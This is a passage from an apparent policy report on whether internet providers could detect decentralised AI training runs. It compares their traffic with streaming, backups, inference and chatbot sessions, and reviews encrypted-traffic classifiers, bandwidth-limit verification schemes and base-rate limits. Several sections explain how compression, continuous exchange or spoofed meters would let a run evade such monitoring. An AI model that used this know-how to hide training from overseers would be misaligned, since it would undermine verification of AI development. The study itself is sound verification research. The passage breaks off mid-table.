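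## Does it look different from video streaming, backups and other large transfers?

An observer with flow records still has to distinguish training from other large transfers. A training site would stand out on almost any home connection, but most features of its traffic are common on business and data-centre lines.

### Home connections

US cable households downloaded an average of 652.8 GB and uploaded 58.2 GB per month in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenVault's *Upstream Ascending* (2026), which uses data from millions of subscribers. Spread evenly over the month, that is about 2 Mb/s down and 0.18 Mb/s up. Fibre customers uploaded an average of 94.1 GB. Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 583 GB per month for British home lines in July 2025, downloads and uploads combined.

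Training produces far more upload traffic than an average household. A Covenant-72B site sent about 4 TB per month, 69 times the average for a cable household, and an INTELLECT-1 site sent almost 300 times that average. Neither run was designed for homes. The Pluralis run is a better test because most of its contributors used consumer graphics cards and some were presumably at home. At the highest rate Pluralis planned for, one machine would upload 13 TB per month, about 140 times the average for a fibre household. Only 0.23% of the cable subscribers in OpenVault's data use more than 5 TB per month, counting both uploads and downloads.

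Some runs would not fit on a typical cable line. The average upload speed that providers sell is 47.3 Mb/s. At that speed, an INTELLECT-1 site would need 52 minutes to send its 18.6 GB, which is longer than the run's 46-minute round. A Covenant-72B site would need under six minutes, but each upload would use all of the line's upload capacity.

The ratio of download to upload is less revealing than the volume. Cable households download 11.2 times as much as they upload, down from 16.6 times in 2019. Covenant-72B's sites downloaded about 16 times as much as they uploaded, so by this measure they looked like ordinary households. INTELLECT-1 would stand out because it uploaded as much as it downloaded.

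A search for heavy upload would miss the reinforcement-learning run INTELLECT-2. A machine that fetched every new version of the model would download 90 to 120 TB per month, at least 130 times the household average, but upload very little. An ordinary cable connection could handle this, since the average download speed for cable customers is 609.2 Mb/s, enough to fetch the 62 GB model in about 14 minutes.

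### Ordinary transfers side by side

Some households upload terabytes for ordinary reasons, such as live streaming. YouTube's *Choose live encoder settings, bitrates, and resolutions* recommends 35 Mb/s for live 4K video at 60 frames per second in the common H.264 format. *YouTube bitrate settings*, a help page by Elisavet for the streaming company Restream, lists the recommendation for 1080p at the same frame rate as 12 Mb/s. A 1080p camera that streamed day and night at that rate would upload 3.9 TB in 30 days, almost exactly what a Covenant-72B site sends. An observer could not tell the two apart by monthly upload volume, but the camera sends a steady stream and receives almost nothing, while the training site sends 2 GB at a time and downloads much more.

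Cloud backup can also use a line's full upload capacity for days. At 47.3 Mb/s, a first backup of 1 TB takes 47 hours and one of 5 TB takes almost ten days (calculated). After that, the software uploads only new or changed files. POTs and PANs' *Broadband Usage 1Q 2026* (2026) notes that OpenVault attributes most of the growth in uploads to computers syncing with the cloud.

The largest recent download event was the release of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* in November 2026. *Virgin Media O2, BT, EE, Comcast, Openreach and toob Report Record Broadband* (Baburajan K, 2026) reports that operators gave the game's size as 190 to 212 GB, and that customers on Virgin Media O2's Gig2 service could download it in under 15 minutes. That requires about 1.7 Gb/s. A Covenant-72B site could download the same amount about every two hours for months.

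The table compares these transfers with three training runs. The streaming figure is calculated from Netflix's stated maximum of 7 GB per hour for 4K, and is close to the 15 Mb/s connection Netflix recommends. The backup and scientific data rows are calculated from example sizes and speeds. File sharing and database replication vary too much to have a typical rate.

| Traffic | Direction | Mean rate | Peak rate | Repeats | Lasts | At the other end |
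|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming video, 4K | Down | Up to 16 Mb/s | Line speed, briefly | Every few seconds | Hours | One video service |
| Live video upload | Up | 12 Mb/s (1080p), 35 Mb/s (4K) | Close to the mean | No | Usually hours | One video service |
| First cloud backup, 1 TB | Up | 47 Mb/s | 47 Mb/s | No, but smaller updates follow | 2 days | One cloud company |
| Game download, 190 GB | Down | 1.7 Gb/s | Line speed | No | 15 minutes | A content delivery network |
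| File sharing | Both | Varies | Line speed | No | Minutes to weeks | Many changing addresses |
| Database replication | Mostly one way | Follows the database's activity | Varies | Continuous or scheduled | Years | One or a few fixed sites |
| Scientific data, 1,000 TB | One way | 10 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | Sometimes | 9 days | One institution |
| INTELLECT-1 | Both equally | 54 Mb/s each way | 300 Mb/s | Every 46 minutes | 42 days | Two neighbours |
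| Covenant-72B | Mostly down | 12 Mb/s up, up to 236 Mb/s down | 225 Mb/s up, 4.3 Gb/s down, if the exchange takes 70 seconds | Every 21 minutes | At least 81 days | One storage company |
| Pluralis | Both | Up to 40 Mb/s up, 60 Mb/s down | Close to the mean | No clear rhythm | 40 days | Trainers and averaging servers |

No column in the table separates all three training runs from all of the ordinary transfers. Large bursts alone are a poor test. Comcast, a large US provider, reported that one game made up about 24% of its traffic at peak times, so a search for single large downloads would have flagged a huge number of players. Cartwright (2026), in *‘GTA 6’ Could Break Traffic Records*, reports that early access to the download spread the traffic over several days.

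Requiring repetition would exclude nearly all of these players, since few people download the same 200 GB twice. Also requiring a long duration would exclude most first backups. That would leave a small group of home users who stream, share files or record from cameras around the clock. File sharing is probably the closest match to Pluralis, because both produce steady traffic in both directions for weeks. The list of computers each one connects to would help distinguish them, since file-sharing software connects to many strangers' computers, which come and go, while a Pluralis contributor exchanged data with the operator's servers and the trainers.

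### Business and data-centre lines

Comparing a site's traffic with a household's does not help to identify training on a company's connection. If a firm's 100 employees each add 2 GB of files to cloud storage per working day, the firm uploads about 4.4 TB in a month, slightly more than a Covenant-72B site does. On a data-centre connection of 10 Gb/s, the site's mean upload would use 0.12% of the capacity and its mean download at most 2.4%. Hosting companies, film studios and research institutes routinely send data day and night, so steady use at weekends is not suspicious.

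The addresses may be equally ordinary. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through cloud storage, which businesses also use for backups. Database replication, which keeps a second copy of a database current at another site, connects the same few addresses for years. Its traffic can look much like that of designs such as Decoupled DiLoCo, which send data between data centres almost continuously. One difference is that replication mostly sends data from the main copy to the others, while a training site often sends as much as it receives.

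Two features would still be unusual on a business line, at least for runs with blocking exchanges. The first is a constant upload size. Covenant-72B's compression always keeps the same number of values, so every upload is the same size, whereas a regular backup grows or shrinks with the number of changed files. Packet sampling would make the measured sizes vary only slightly.

The other difference is timing. Office software tends to run at set times, such as five minutes past every hour. Covenant-72B's rounds took about 21 minutes and 10 seconds, so if one upload began on the hour, the next three would begin at about 21 minutes past, 42 minutes past, and three and a half minutes past the following hour. Over a day, the start times would spread across the whole hour. INTELLECT-1's would too, though less evenly, because its exchanges varied in length.

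Some systems unrelated to AI training share one or both of these features. A weather service that publishes forecasts on a fixed grid sends files of similar size at regular intervals. A camera system may upload recordings of equal length as each one finishes. Both send data mainly in one direction, which would distinguish them from INTELLECT-1, but not from a Covenant-72B site if the observer could see only the site's uploads.

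The hardest case is harmless training such as federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without giving each other their data. Fressancourt and colleagues give the example of hospitals, which often have their own computers and hold records they cannot freely share. The hospitals would exchange model updates at intervals, much as DiLoCo's sites do. An observer who identified this as low-communication training would be right, but the model might be thousands of times smaller than the ones regulators worry about. To tell the difference, the observer would have to consider the size of the updates and how much computing power the sites have.

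### How encrypted-traffic classification works

An observer can have software learn the differences from examples rather than write rules by hand. Pekár and colleagues describe the four main steps of the usual procedure for flow records.

1. The observer turns each connection into a list of numbers, called features. Common ones are the total bytes in each direction, the duration, the average packet size and the gaps between packets. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set.
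2. The observer collects examples and labels each one with the activity that produced it. The labels may come from unencrypted parts of the traffic, such as the name of the website in the opening messages, or from machines the observer controls.
3. A learning program searches for combinations of features that separate the labels.
4. The observer tests the resulting classifier on examples that the program has not seen, and counts how many it labels correctly.

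A decision tree is one of the simplest classifiers. For training traffic, it might first check whether a line uploads more than 1 TB per month, and then whether the line's largest uploads differ in size by less than 5%. The learning program chooses the checks and the thresholds. This tree would label a Covenant-72B site as training and a company's daily backup as something else. It would also label the camera system as training, unless the examples included such systems and the program found a further check that separates them. A random forest combines the labels from many trees. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used neural networks that take the sequence of packets directly as input.

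The main difficulty in building a classifier to recognise low-communication training is the shortage of examples. An observer can record thousands of hours of video streaming in a week, but only a few large training runs over the internet have been public. The observer could produce more examples by training small models across rented machines, but these would cover only the designs the observer thought to try, and the classifier might not recognise others.

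A fair test would also leave out whole runs, for example by training the classifier on INTELLECT-1 and testing it on Covenant-72B. If the classifier were instead trained on half of Covenant-72B's 5,500 rounds and tested on the other half, it could score almost 100% by memorising the size of that run's payload, and still miss every other run. Even a test on separate runs would be a poor measure of false alarms unless it included a realistic variety of innocent traffic.

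### Why a film can be recognised and a pseudo-gradient cannot

Under favourable conditions, an observer can tell which film someone is streaming even though the traffic is encrypted. A streaming service cuts each film into segments a few seconds long, and the viewer's device requests them one after another. Scenes with a lot of movement need more data than still ones, so the segments differ in size, and encryption barely changes those sizes. An observer who has already played the film and recorded its segment sizes can look for the same sequence on someone else's connection.

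An observer can usually identify a film from the segment sizes in a short stretch of it. If the observer could distinguish 50 sizes and each segment's size were independent of the last, ten segments could form 50¹⁰ sequences, or about 10¹⁷. Neighbouring scenes tend to be similar, so the real number is lower, but it is still far larger than the number of films. The method works because the service sends the same stored files to every viewer, including the observer, who can catalogue the segment sizes of a few thousand films given enough time.

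An observer outside the run could not build a catalogue of pseudo-gradients to match traffic against, because a site produces a new one every round and sends it only to the other participants. Transfer sizes would not help to tell one pseudo-gradient from another either, because they stay the same. A Covenant-72B site uploads 1.97 GB every round, whereas a film might produce segments of 6.1, 8.4 and 7.2 megabytes.

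An observer who did not know the compression could not tell a model of 72 billion parameters at 0.22 bits each from one of 2 billion at 8 bits each, because the transfers would be about the same size. The observer also could not learn anything from that size about the training text or what the model can do.

A long series of equal transfers can help an observer recognise that a line may carry training traffic, though not identify the model. Successive film segments are rarely exactly the same size, and the same is true of backups of a changing set of files, so equal transfers suggest a machine that sends the same kind of data each time. Bursts alone are weak evidence, because a streaming device that fetches one segment at a time also produces them. At 16 Mb/s, a four-second video segment is about 8 megabytes, roughly 1/250 the size of a Covenant-72B upload.

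### Outdated data and false shortcuts

Published classifiers often score above 90%, but Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK*, a systematic review, that many of these scores are misleading. High scores alone therefore don't show that training traffic would be easy to recognise. They examined classifiers that read the raw bytes of packets, including the addresses at the front and the encrypted content.

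Many of the studies relied on data collected before 2018, and most of that traffic was unencrypted. In four widely used collections, the share of unencrypted connections was 98.9%, 94.7%, 89.3% and 69.7%. These figures may be too high, because the reviewers counted a connection as encrypted only if it used a standard internet encryption protocol, such as TLS. By October 2024, more than 93% of the pages opened in Google Chrome were encrypted. A classifier trained on the older data could therefore use content that is now hidden.

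Wickramasinghe and colleagues hid parts of the data, then retrained and retested two leading classifiers, ET-BERT and YaTC, to find out which parts the classifiers relied on. Each had to sort modern encrypted traffic into ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The table gives average accuracy.

| Information available | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96% | 90% |
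| Everything except addresses and port numbers | 51% | 62% |

Much of the apparent accuracy therefore came from recognising addresses, which fails when a service moves to a new one. A classifier trained on Covenant-72B's traffic could similarly treat Cloudflare's addresses as the sign of training. It would then flag ordinary Cloudflare customers and miss a run that used another company's storage.

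Other shortcuts arose when packets from the same connection appeared in both the training examples and the test. Some numbers in a packet's header start at a random value and then rise slowly, so packets from the same connection have similar values. In tests that split connections this way, scrambling these numbers reduced ET-BERT's accuracy from 63% to 57% and YaTC's from 60% to 55%. The loss is small compared with the effect of hiding addresses, but none of the studies in the review had removed these numbers.

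The review also tested the common assumption that software can learn faint patterns in encrypted content. Given only encrypted content, ET-BERT scored between 9% and 14%, which is close to guessing, and YaTC scored between 22% and 38%. YaTC's scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced the content with random bytes of the same length. When they replaced it with identical bytes, which left only the length, its scores rose to between 33% and 50%. YaTC had learned from the length, and the encrypted bytes had made that harder. This agrees with the design of TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, which leaves length as the only property of encrypted content that software can learn from.

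Given these results, an observer should not expect to find signs of a pseudo-gradient in encrypted bytes. But the review deliberately left out classifiers based on sizes and timing, which would suit training traffic best, so its low scores are not evidence that those classifiers would fail.

### Real networks and changes over time

Classifiers that work well in the laboratory may not work as well on a provider's network. Pekár and colleagues write that a substantial gap remains between research and practical use in production networks, which they attribute partly to measurement. Packet sampling, for example, lengthens the recorded time between packets and can miss short connections entirely. A classifier trained on complete recordings would then receive different feature values for the same activity.

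Traffic also changes after a classifier has been built, which is called drift. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that two classifiers, ET-BERT and YaTC, relied partly on details that depend on the time of recording, such as timestamps and congestion. Scrambling these details reduced ET-BERT's accuracy from 63% to 57% and YaTC's from 60% to 56%. The experiment shows one reason accuracy declines, but measuring how quickly it declines on a live network would require testing the same classifier on traffic from later months.

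As ordinary households use more data, training becomes less conspicuous. Telecompaper's *Global Q3 uploads reach over 59.4 GB per subscriber* reports that average uploads in the third quarter of 2026 were 24% higher than the 48 GB of a year earlier. OpenVault links the growth to cloud storage, security cameras and AI tools. For the first quarter, OpenVault's *OVBI* (2026) attributed 25.5% of uploads on connections of 1 Gb/s or faster to "AI cloud sync". The share of cable subscribers who use more than 5 TB per month is still tiny, but it grew by 34% in a year. At that pace, a fixed threshold of 5 TB would flag twice as many lines in about two and a half years.

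Training methods have changed even faster. An observer who trained a classifier on INTELLECT-1's traffic in late 2024 would have needed new examples for Covenant-72B, and again for Decoupled DiLoCo in April 2026. The observer could have obtained those examples only after the designs became public.

### What packet captures of training show

Direct packet-level measurements of training traffic are more encouraging for an observer, although they come from an artificial setting. Camilli trained DistilGPT2, a language model with 82 million parameters, in two isolated software environments on a single server, and recorded the start of every packet that crossed the virtual network between them. This was ordinary data-parallel training with an exchange at every step, not low-communication training. The server had no AI chips, so the steps were slow, with a median of 20 seconds, and the exchanges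 were far enough apart to see clearly.

The traffic came in bursts with almost no traffic between them, the "on-off" pattern that Fressancourt and colleagues had described but not measured. A typical burst lasted 3.7 seconds, or about 18% of a typical step, which is also the duty cycle of INTELLECT-1.

The exchanges were almost identical in size, which is the most useful result for an observer. The smallest of the 25 was 656.248 megabytes and the largest 656.296, a difference of less than 0.01%. Each site sent half of the total. The total also closely matches what we would expect from the model's size. With two sites in a ring, each sends one full payload, and two payloads of 81,912,576 parameters at four bytes each come to 655.3 megabytes. Someone who knew the format could have estimated the number of parameters from the traffic to within 0.2%.

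Timing was much less stable. Bursts took between 0.6 and 9.0 seconds, and one step lasted 92 seconds. The two copies of the model competed for the same four processor cores, which probably made the timing more erratic than it would be on dedicated machines. Still, the number of bytes in each burst would have been a far more dependable feature for a classifier than duration or speed.

Camilli also changed the training settings. Processing twice as much text per step reduced the number of exchanges from 25 to 12 but left their size unchanged. Using 64 bits per number instead of 32 doubled the total traffic. The payload formula predicts both results, which supports using it for runs that nobody has measured. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B also used a fixed number of bits per parameter, so their payloads should have been just as constant.

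The pattern would be harder to recognise on real links. Camilli's virtual network carried no other traffic, and special marker packets showed exactly where each exchange began and ended. An outside observer would have to infer those boundaries from the traffic itself. Senders would retransmit lost packets, making the byte counts vary more, and a VPN could merge the exchange with other data. Camilli measured the bursts but did not test whether a classifier could pick them out of mixed traffic. Testing this for low-communication training would require running the training between distant sites over the public internet, recording the traffic as a provider would, and mixing those records with backups, replication and federated learning from real customers.

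## Can an observer tell training from inference?

The chips that train a large model can also run one for users, so an observer who finds a site full of AI chips still has to work out which they are doing. An observer who can measure the traffic between machines inside the building has a good chance of telling, because ordinary training moves far more data between them than inference does. An observer outside the building can't see that traffic, and training and inference are much harder to tell apart from the traffic that leaves the building, especially if the training uses heavy compression.

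### Why copies in training have to communicate

Training and inference differ in the traffic between copies of a model. A company with many users runs many copies, and each answers requests without needing anything from the others. The copies in a training run have to exchange updates, because they would drift apart if they never combined what they had learned. In both training and inference, a large model may be spread over dozens of chips that exchange data constantly, so the traffic within a copy does not distinguish the two.

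Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that ordinary training needs about 100,000 times as much communication as inference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of the model has to send and receive about 1.3 TB of 16-bit gradients at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, this comes to a few times 10¹¹ bytes per second, which they round to 10¹¹. For inference, they assume a group of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, the group needs about 1.4 million bytes per second, or roughly 10⁶.

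*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a similar calculation for the 405-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 on groups of 128 H100 chips. Each group would need 131 GB/s in each direction for training and at most 85 kB/s for inference, a ratio of 1.5 million. For low-communication training, the paper assumes that each exchange is 100 times smaller and happens 100 times less often. That lowers the training figure to 13.1 MB/s (1 MB/s is 8 Mb/s), only about 150 times the inference figure. The assumed 10,000-fold reduction is rough but not absurd, since Covenant-72B's uploads were 73 times smaller than 16-bit gradients and happened once every 30 steps, a total reduction of about 2,200 times (calculated).

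### An experiment with four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the difference. They were testing a proposed way to enforce an international agreement on AI. Inspectors would limit the bandwidth between groups of chips to a level that permits inference but makes large training runs impractically slow. The test used two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips (an older Nvidia data-centre model), connected by a 100 Gb/s link. A program on each machine reported its traffic every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages.

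| Activity | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, two small language models | 2 to 3 GB/s, continuous |
| DiLoCo training, 8 billion parameters, $H$ = 500 | Spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, with no traffic between them |
| Text inference, 70 billion parameters | About 10 kB/s, with brief spikes |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Bursts of up to 700 kB/s |
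| Video generation | Under 1 MB/s, with longer gaps between bursts |

One of the two models in the first row was a mixture of experts, and its traffic was similar to the other's. Of the inference workloads, image generation came closest to training, but its traffic was still thousands of times below that of ordinary training.

DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but it was still easy to detect because the researchers had set an alarm at 1 MB/s and each spike was at least 150 times higher. They also proposed a second alarm for any machine that transferred more than 2 GB in an hour, since a program that checks every 15 seconds can miss a short burst.

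The height of the spikes probably reflects the averaging more than the speed of the transfers. At 32 bits per parameter, the payload is 32 GB, which a 100 Gb/s link can carry in about three seconds. Averaged over five minutes, it would appear as a spike of about 0.11 GB/s. At that size, the 100 GB total corresponds to about three exchanges.

The experiment supports the basic claim about communication between copies, but it used only four chips and small models, far below the scale of a commercial data centre. Production systems combine several ways of dividing a model and might produce more traffic during inference. The meters were software running on the operator's own machines inside the facility. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable", meaning that a dishonest operator could report false numbers.

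The researchers tested only plain DiLoCo, without compression, which is the most important limitation for low-communication training. Covenant-72B's compression would reduce the same model's payload from 32 GB to about 0.22 GB. Averaged over five minutes, that is about 0.7 MB/s, the same as the bursts from image generation (calculated). The researchers say they do not know whether someone could train a dangerous model with substantially less traffic than they measured.

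### What a busy inference rack sends and receives

A threshold for training is useful only if ordinary inference stays below it, and the four-chip experiment did not test a fully loaded modern system. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates what such a system would need. The company is developing a product that would limit the traffic of each rack of chips. It calculated the figures with an AI research tool and had not built or tested the design when it published them.

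The estimate is for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips serving a model with 6 trillion parameters. At full speed, the rack could process about 450,000 input tokens per second. Text averages about four bytes per token, so the rack would receive 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with a generous allowance for encryption, formatting and repeated transmissions. Images take more bytes per token, and a workload with many images could bring the total to 30 to 60 MB/s.

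The rack would send 1 to 2 MB/s of text. This could rise to 10 MB/s if users asked for embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. To leave room for these uses, Lucid Computing proposes a limit of 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute.

The text estimate is close to Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1.4 MB/s for a rack of the same size, although neither figure was measured. The proposed limits differ much more. Lucid Computing's limit is 125 times the 1 MB/s that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for their small cluster, and 1,000 times the 1 Mb/s that the 2025 paper suggested for 128 older chips. Faster chips and heavier kinds of inference explain part of the gap. Evidently, no single traffic level separates inference from training on all hardware.

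Lucid Computing's limit is meant to stop developers from training models about ten times larger than those the racks serve, rather than to detect training in general. Such a model would not fit in one rack during training, so every inner step would require sending data over the restricted links. The company says its figures do not cover training a model that fits in a single rack, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within one.

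### How compression narrows the gap

The table compares Lucid Computing's estimates with the mean rates of the two best-documented training runs over the internet. The per-chip figures are calculated and are only a rough guide because the chips differ in speed.

| Activity | Chips | Received | Sent | Received per chip | Sent per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text inference | 72 | 5–6 MB/s | 1–2 MB/s | 0.07–0.08 MB/s | 0.01–0.03 MB/s |
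| Heaviest inference | 72 | 30–60 MB/s | 10 MB/s | 0.4–0.8 MB/s | 0.14 MB/s |
| INTELLECT-1 | 8 | 6.8 MB/s | 6.8 MB/s | 0.8 MB/s | 0.8 MB/s |
| Covenant-72B | 8 | up to 30 MB/s | 1.5 MB/s | up to 3.7 MB/s | 0.19 MB/s |

A Covenant-72B site sent about as much data as a rack that serves text and received about as much as one that serves images, so an observer who knew only the totals could not tell training from inference. An observer who also knew the number of chips would have a better chance, because the training site received at least four times as much per chip as the heaviest inference. Uploads would help less, because the site sent only about a third more per chip than the highest inference figure.

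The factor of 100,000 between ordinary training and inference has therefore shrunk to less than ten for the heaviest kinds of inference, and to about fifty for downloads in text inference. It could shrink further. With 500 inner steps per round instead of 30, a Covenant-72B site would receive about 0.24 MB/s per chip and send about 0.01 MB/s, although the model would probably be worse. Traffic volume would then hardly help an observer.

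Timing might still help an observer tell training from inference, since a 37 GB download every 21 minutes can have the same average data rate as thousands of small requests every second. Lidin and colleagues kept the computing period fixed, so Covenant-72B's bursts did not follow user demand. But a run that exchanged data almost continuously, as in Decoupled DiLoCo, would not have those bursts.

### What an outside observer would see

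All of these comparisons assume that the observer can measure the traffic of one group of chips. An internet provider normally sees only the traffic entering and leaving the whole building, which can reverse the result. An ordinary training run in a single data centre may move 10¹¹ bytes per second between its machines but send almost nothing outside. A data centre serving millions of users sends and receives data all day, so an outside observer would see more traffic from inference than from training.

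A building that uses a lot of electricity but has little network traffic might be used for training. It could equally be used for scientific computing, or for inference for a small number of customers. The amount of traffic can suggest low-communication training only when the run extends over several sites, and then the observer has to separate the training traffic from everything else on the connection.

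A data centre with 10,000 chips serving text at the rates in the table would receive about 6 Gb/s and send about 1.7 Gb/s. Adding one Covenant-72B site would increase incoming traffic by about 4% and outgoing traffic by less than 1% (calculated). Changes in demand over the day would be far larger, so the training would not be noticeable in the totals.

Flow records would help more than traffic totals. Requests from the public come from many addresses, mostly in short connections, and are less frequent at night. A training site exchanges data with the same few partners for weeks. But many inference services also have few visible partners. A company might send all its users' requests through one gateway, or rent chips to process documents for a single customer day and night. Traffic from thousands of users is therefore good evidence of inference, but its absence is only weak evidence of training.

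Even clear evidence of inference does not rule out training elsewhere in the same building. To check for that, someone would need to account for everything that crosses the boundary. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world and record the traffic for later checking in a way that both sides trust. The device's position on the network would be close to an internet provider's, but installing it requires the operator's cooperation.

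### Inference that sends data between sites

The assumption that inference needs little communication between sites may become less reliable. A language model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. During decoding, it uses this cache to write the answer one token at a time. The two stages suit different kinds of chips, so a company may want to run them in different places and send the cache from one to the other.

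*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, describes a system that does this over ordinary Ethernet links between data centres. One cluster of 32 H200 chips handles prefill for long requests, and another cluster of 64 less powerful H20 chips writes the answers. Using measured processing speeds for a model with a trillion parameters, the researchers calculated that the first cluster would send an average of 13 Gb/s to the second.

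That is about 1,000 times the upload of a Covenant-72B site, or 270 times as much per chip. An observer who treated heavy, long-lasting traffic between two groups of AI chips as a sign of training would flag this system long before flagging Covenant-72B. Older model designs would send more. One eight-chip group running such a model produced its cache at 60 Gb/s, and rates this high have so far kept the two stages within one data centre. Newer designs have much smaller caches, so traffic of this kind between data centres could become common.

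Inference traffic would still differ from training traffic. The cache travels in one direction, while the sites in a ring or in Decoupled DiLoCo send about as much as they receive. The amount of inference traffic would also depend on user demand. Individual cache transfers vary with the length of the input, from about 0.2 GB for 1,000 tokens to 2.4 GB for 128,000, whereas a training payload with fixed compression stays the same size. However, a provider may not be able to separate individual transfers if the system keeps its connections open.

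### Model loading, reinforcement learning and adapters

A machine has to load a model's parameters before it can run the model. In the four-chip experiment, this loading exceeded the 1 MB/s limit even though the machines were only going to do inference. At the 1 Mb/s limit the 2025 paper suggests, loading the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 75 days, so the paper proposes allowing short periods of fast transfer.

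To an outside observer, loading a model looks like a single large download. The observer could distinguish it from training by waiting to see whether more downloads follow. This would work less well for a hosting company that frequently replaces its models.

Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference because it consists mostly of inference. INTELLECT-2's repeated 62 GB downloads of the model were conspicuous, but *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* found that newer software can greatly shrink such downloads.

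The saving comes from rounding. The machines that write the practice answers use a 16-bit format that cannot represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value. Reinforcement learning changes most parameters by less than this in a single step, so about 99% of parameters are unchanged after rounding. The trainer sends only the parameters whose rounded values have changed. It keeps its own copy at full precision, so small changes accumulate there until they are large enough to alter the rounded value.

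For a model of 7 billion parameters, this reduced each update from 14 GB to 140 MB without loss of accuracy. If INTELLECT-2's updates shrank by the same factor, each machine would download about 0.6 GB every 22 to 29 minutes, or roughly 0.4 MB/s on average (calculated). That is less than a busy inference rack receives in text alone. The machine would also be doing the same kind of work as an inference server, so an observer could use little except the regular updates to tell the two apart.

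Another difficult case is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. For an 8-billion-parameter model, an adapter with 1% as many parameters would have an uncompressed payload of 320 MB instead of 32 GB. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test LoRA or reinforcement learning, and warn that bandwidth limits may not work for either. Developers mostly use adapters to adjust existing models, so a regulator concerned only with new frontier models could ignore many LoRA runs. Reinforcement learning is harder to ignore because it can make a model substantially more capable.

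### Recognising chatbot traffic

An observer could also look for signs of inference. Chatbots usually send an answer in a stream of small packets as the model generates it, and encryption does not hide the packets' sizes or timing.

In *MINT*, Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family. A text session began with a short upload, followed by a pause while the server processed the request, and then the answer. When the server streamed the answer, it arrived in bursts typically about 10 milliseconds apart, whereas a video player's bursts are seconds apart. The chatbot timing was similar over wired, Wi-Fi and 5G connections, which suggests that it depends on the service rather than the network.

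*Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), tested whether these patterns could identify conversations about whether money laundering is legal. The researchers sent 100 versions of this question, many times each, to 28 commercial models, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, their classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that reaches 100% only if a classifier finds every target conversation with no false alarms.

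The researchers also projected, from a much smaller test, what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic. For 17 models, a classifier could still find at least 5% of the target conversations without any false alarms, though they advise interpreting this estimate cautiously. Providers can alter the traffic patterns, but this may not be enough. A countermeasure that some have adopted reduced the classifier's score for one model only from 97.5% to 92.9%.

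Traffic can also reveal which model wrote an answer. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and identified the right one 97.7% of the time, without using internet addresses. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling a model repeatedly, *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a system called AgentPrint that identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

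If an observer can tell ten chatbots apart, telling a chatbot's answer from a 2 GB upload of pseudo-gradients should be much easier. But Pouryousef and colleagues worked under favourable conditions. They recorded the traffic at the user's end, assumed that the observer could separate one exchange from the next, and had their classifier choose only among models whose traffic it had been trained on. None of these experiments tested whether a classifier could find training traffic among chatbot answers.

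A network provider near the data centre would have a much less detailed view. If its equipment recorded one packet in 1,000, it would have only a 39% chance of recording any part of a 500-packet answer (calculated), and its records would not show the 10-millisecond rhythm. A provider that captured every packet could try to identify and exclude the users' conversations, but the remaining traffic might still be backups, a model being loaded, or training.

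## Could a search of a whole country's traffic find an unknown run?

Training sites are so rare among a country's internet lines that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose a country has 10 million lines and 100 of them belong to a secret training run. A detector that catches 99% of the training sites and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other lines would find 99 of the sites, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent lines. Investigators would have to check about 100 innocent customers for every site they found.

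### The base-rate problem

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the share of lines that are training sites (the base rate, $\pi$), the share of those sites that the detector catches ($s$), and the false-positive rate ($f$):

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 1 in 100,000. An alarm has even odds of being correct when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the example's 0.1%. For nine alarms in ten to be correct, the rate would have to be about 1 in 900,000. Catching more of the sites would hardly help, because catching all of them would add only one hit.

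An observer can lower the false-positive rate by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but *Early-MFC* (2025), a paper on matching traffic flows, points out that a stricter threshold can also reject true matches. A detector that catches 99% of sites at a false-positive rate of 0.1% may catch far fewer at 0.001%.

Simple rules are not nearly accurate enough to find an unknown run. In OpenVault's data, 0.23% of cable subscribers use more than 5 TB a month. At that rate, a rule that flagged every line above 5 TB would flag 23,000 of 10 million cable lines, nearly all of them unconnected to AI training.

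The number of sites matters too. Rahman's simulator estimates how many sites a developer would need if each stayed within the 16-H100 limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement. The last two columns of the table apply the example's 10 million lines and 99% catch rate to those estimates.

| Training compute equal to that of | Sites | False alarms per site found, at 0.1% | False-positive rate for even odds |
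|---|---|---|---|
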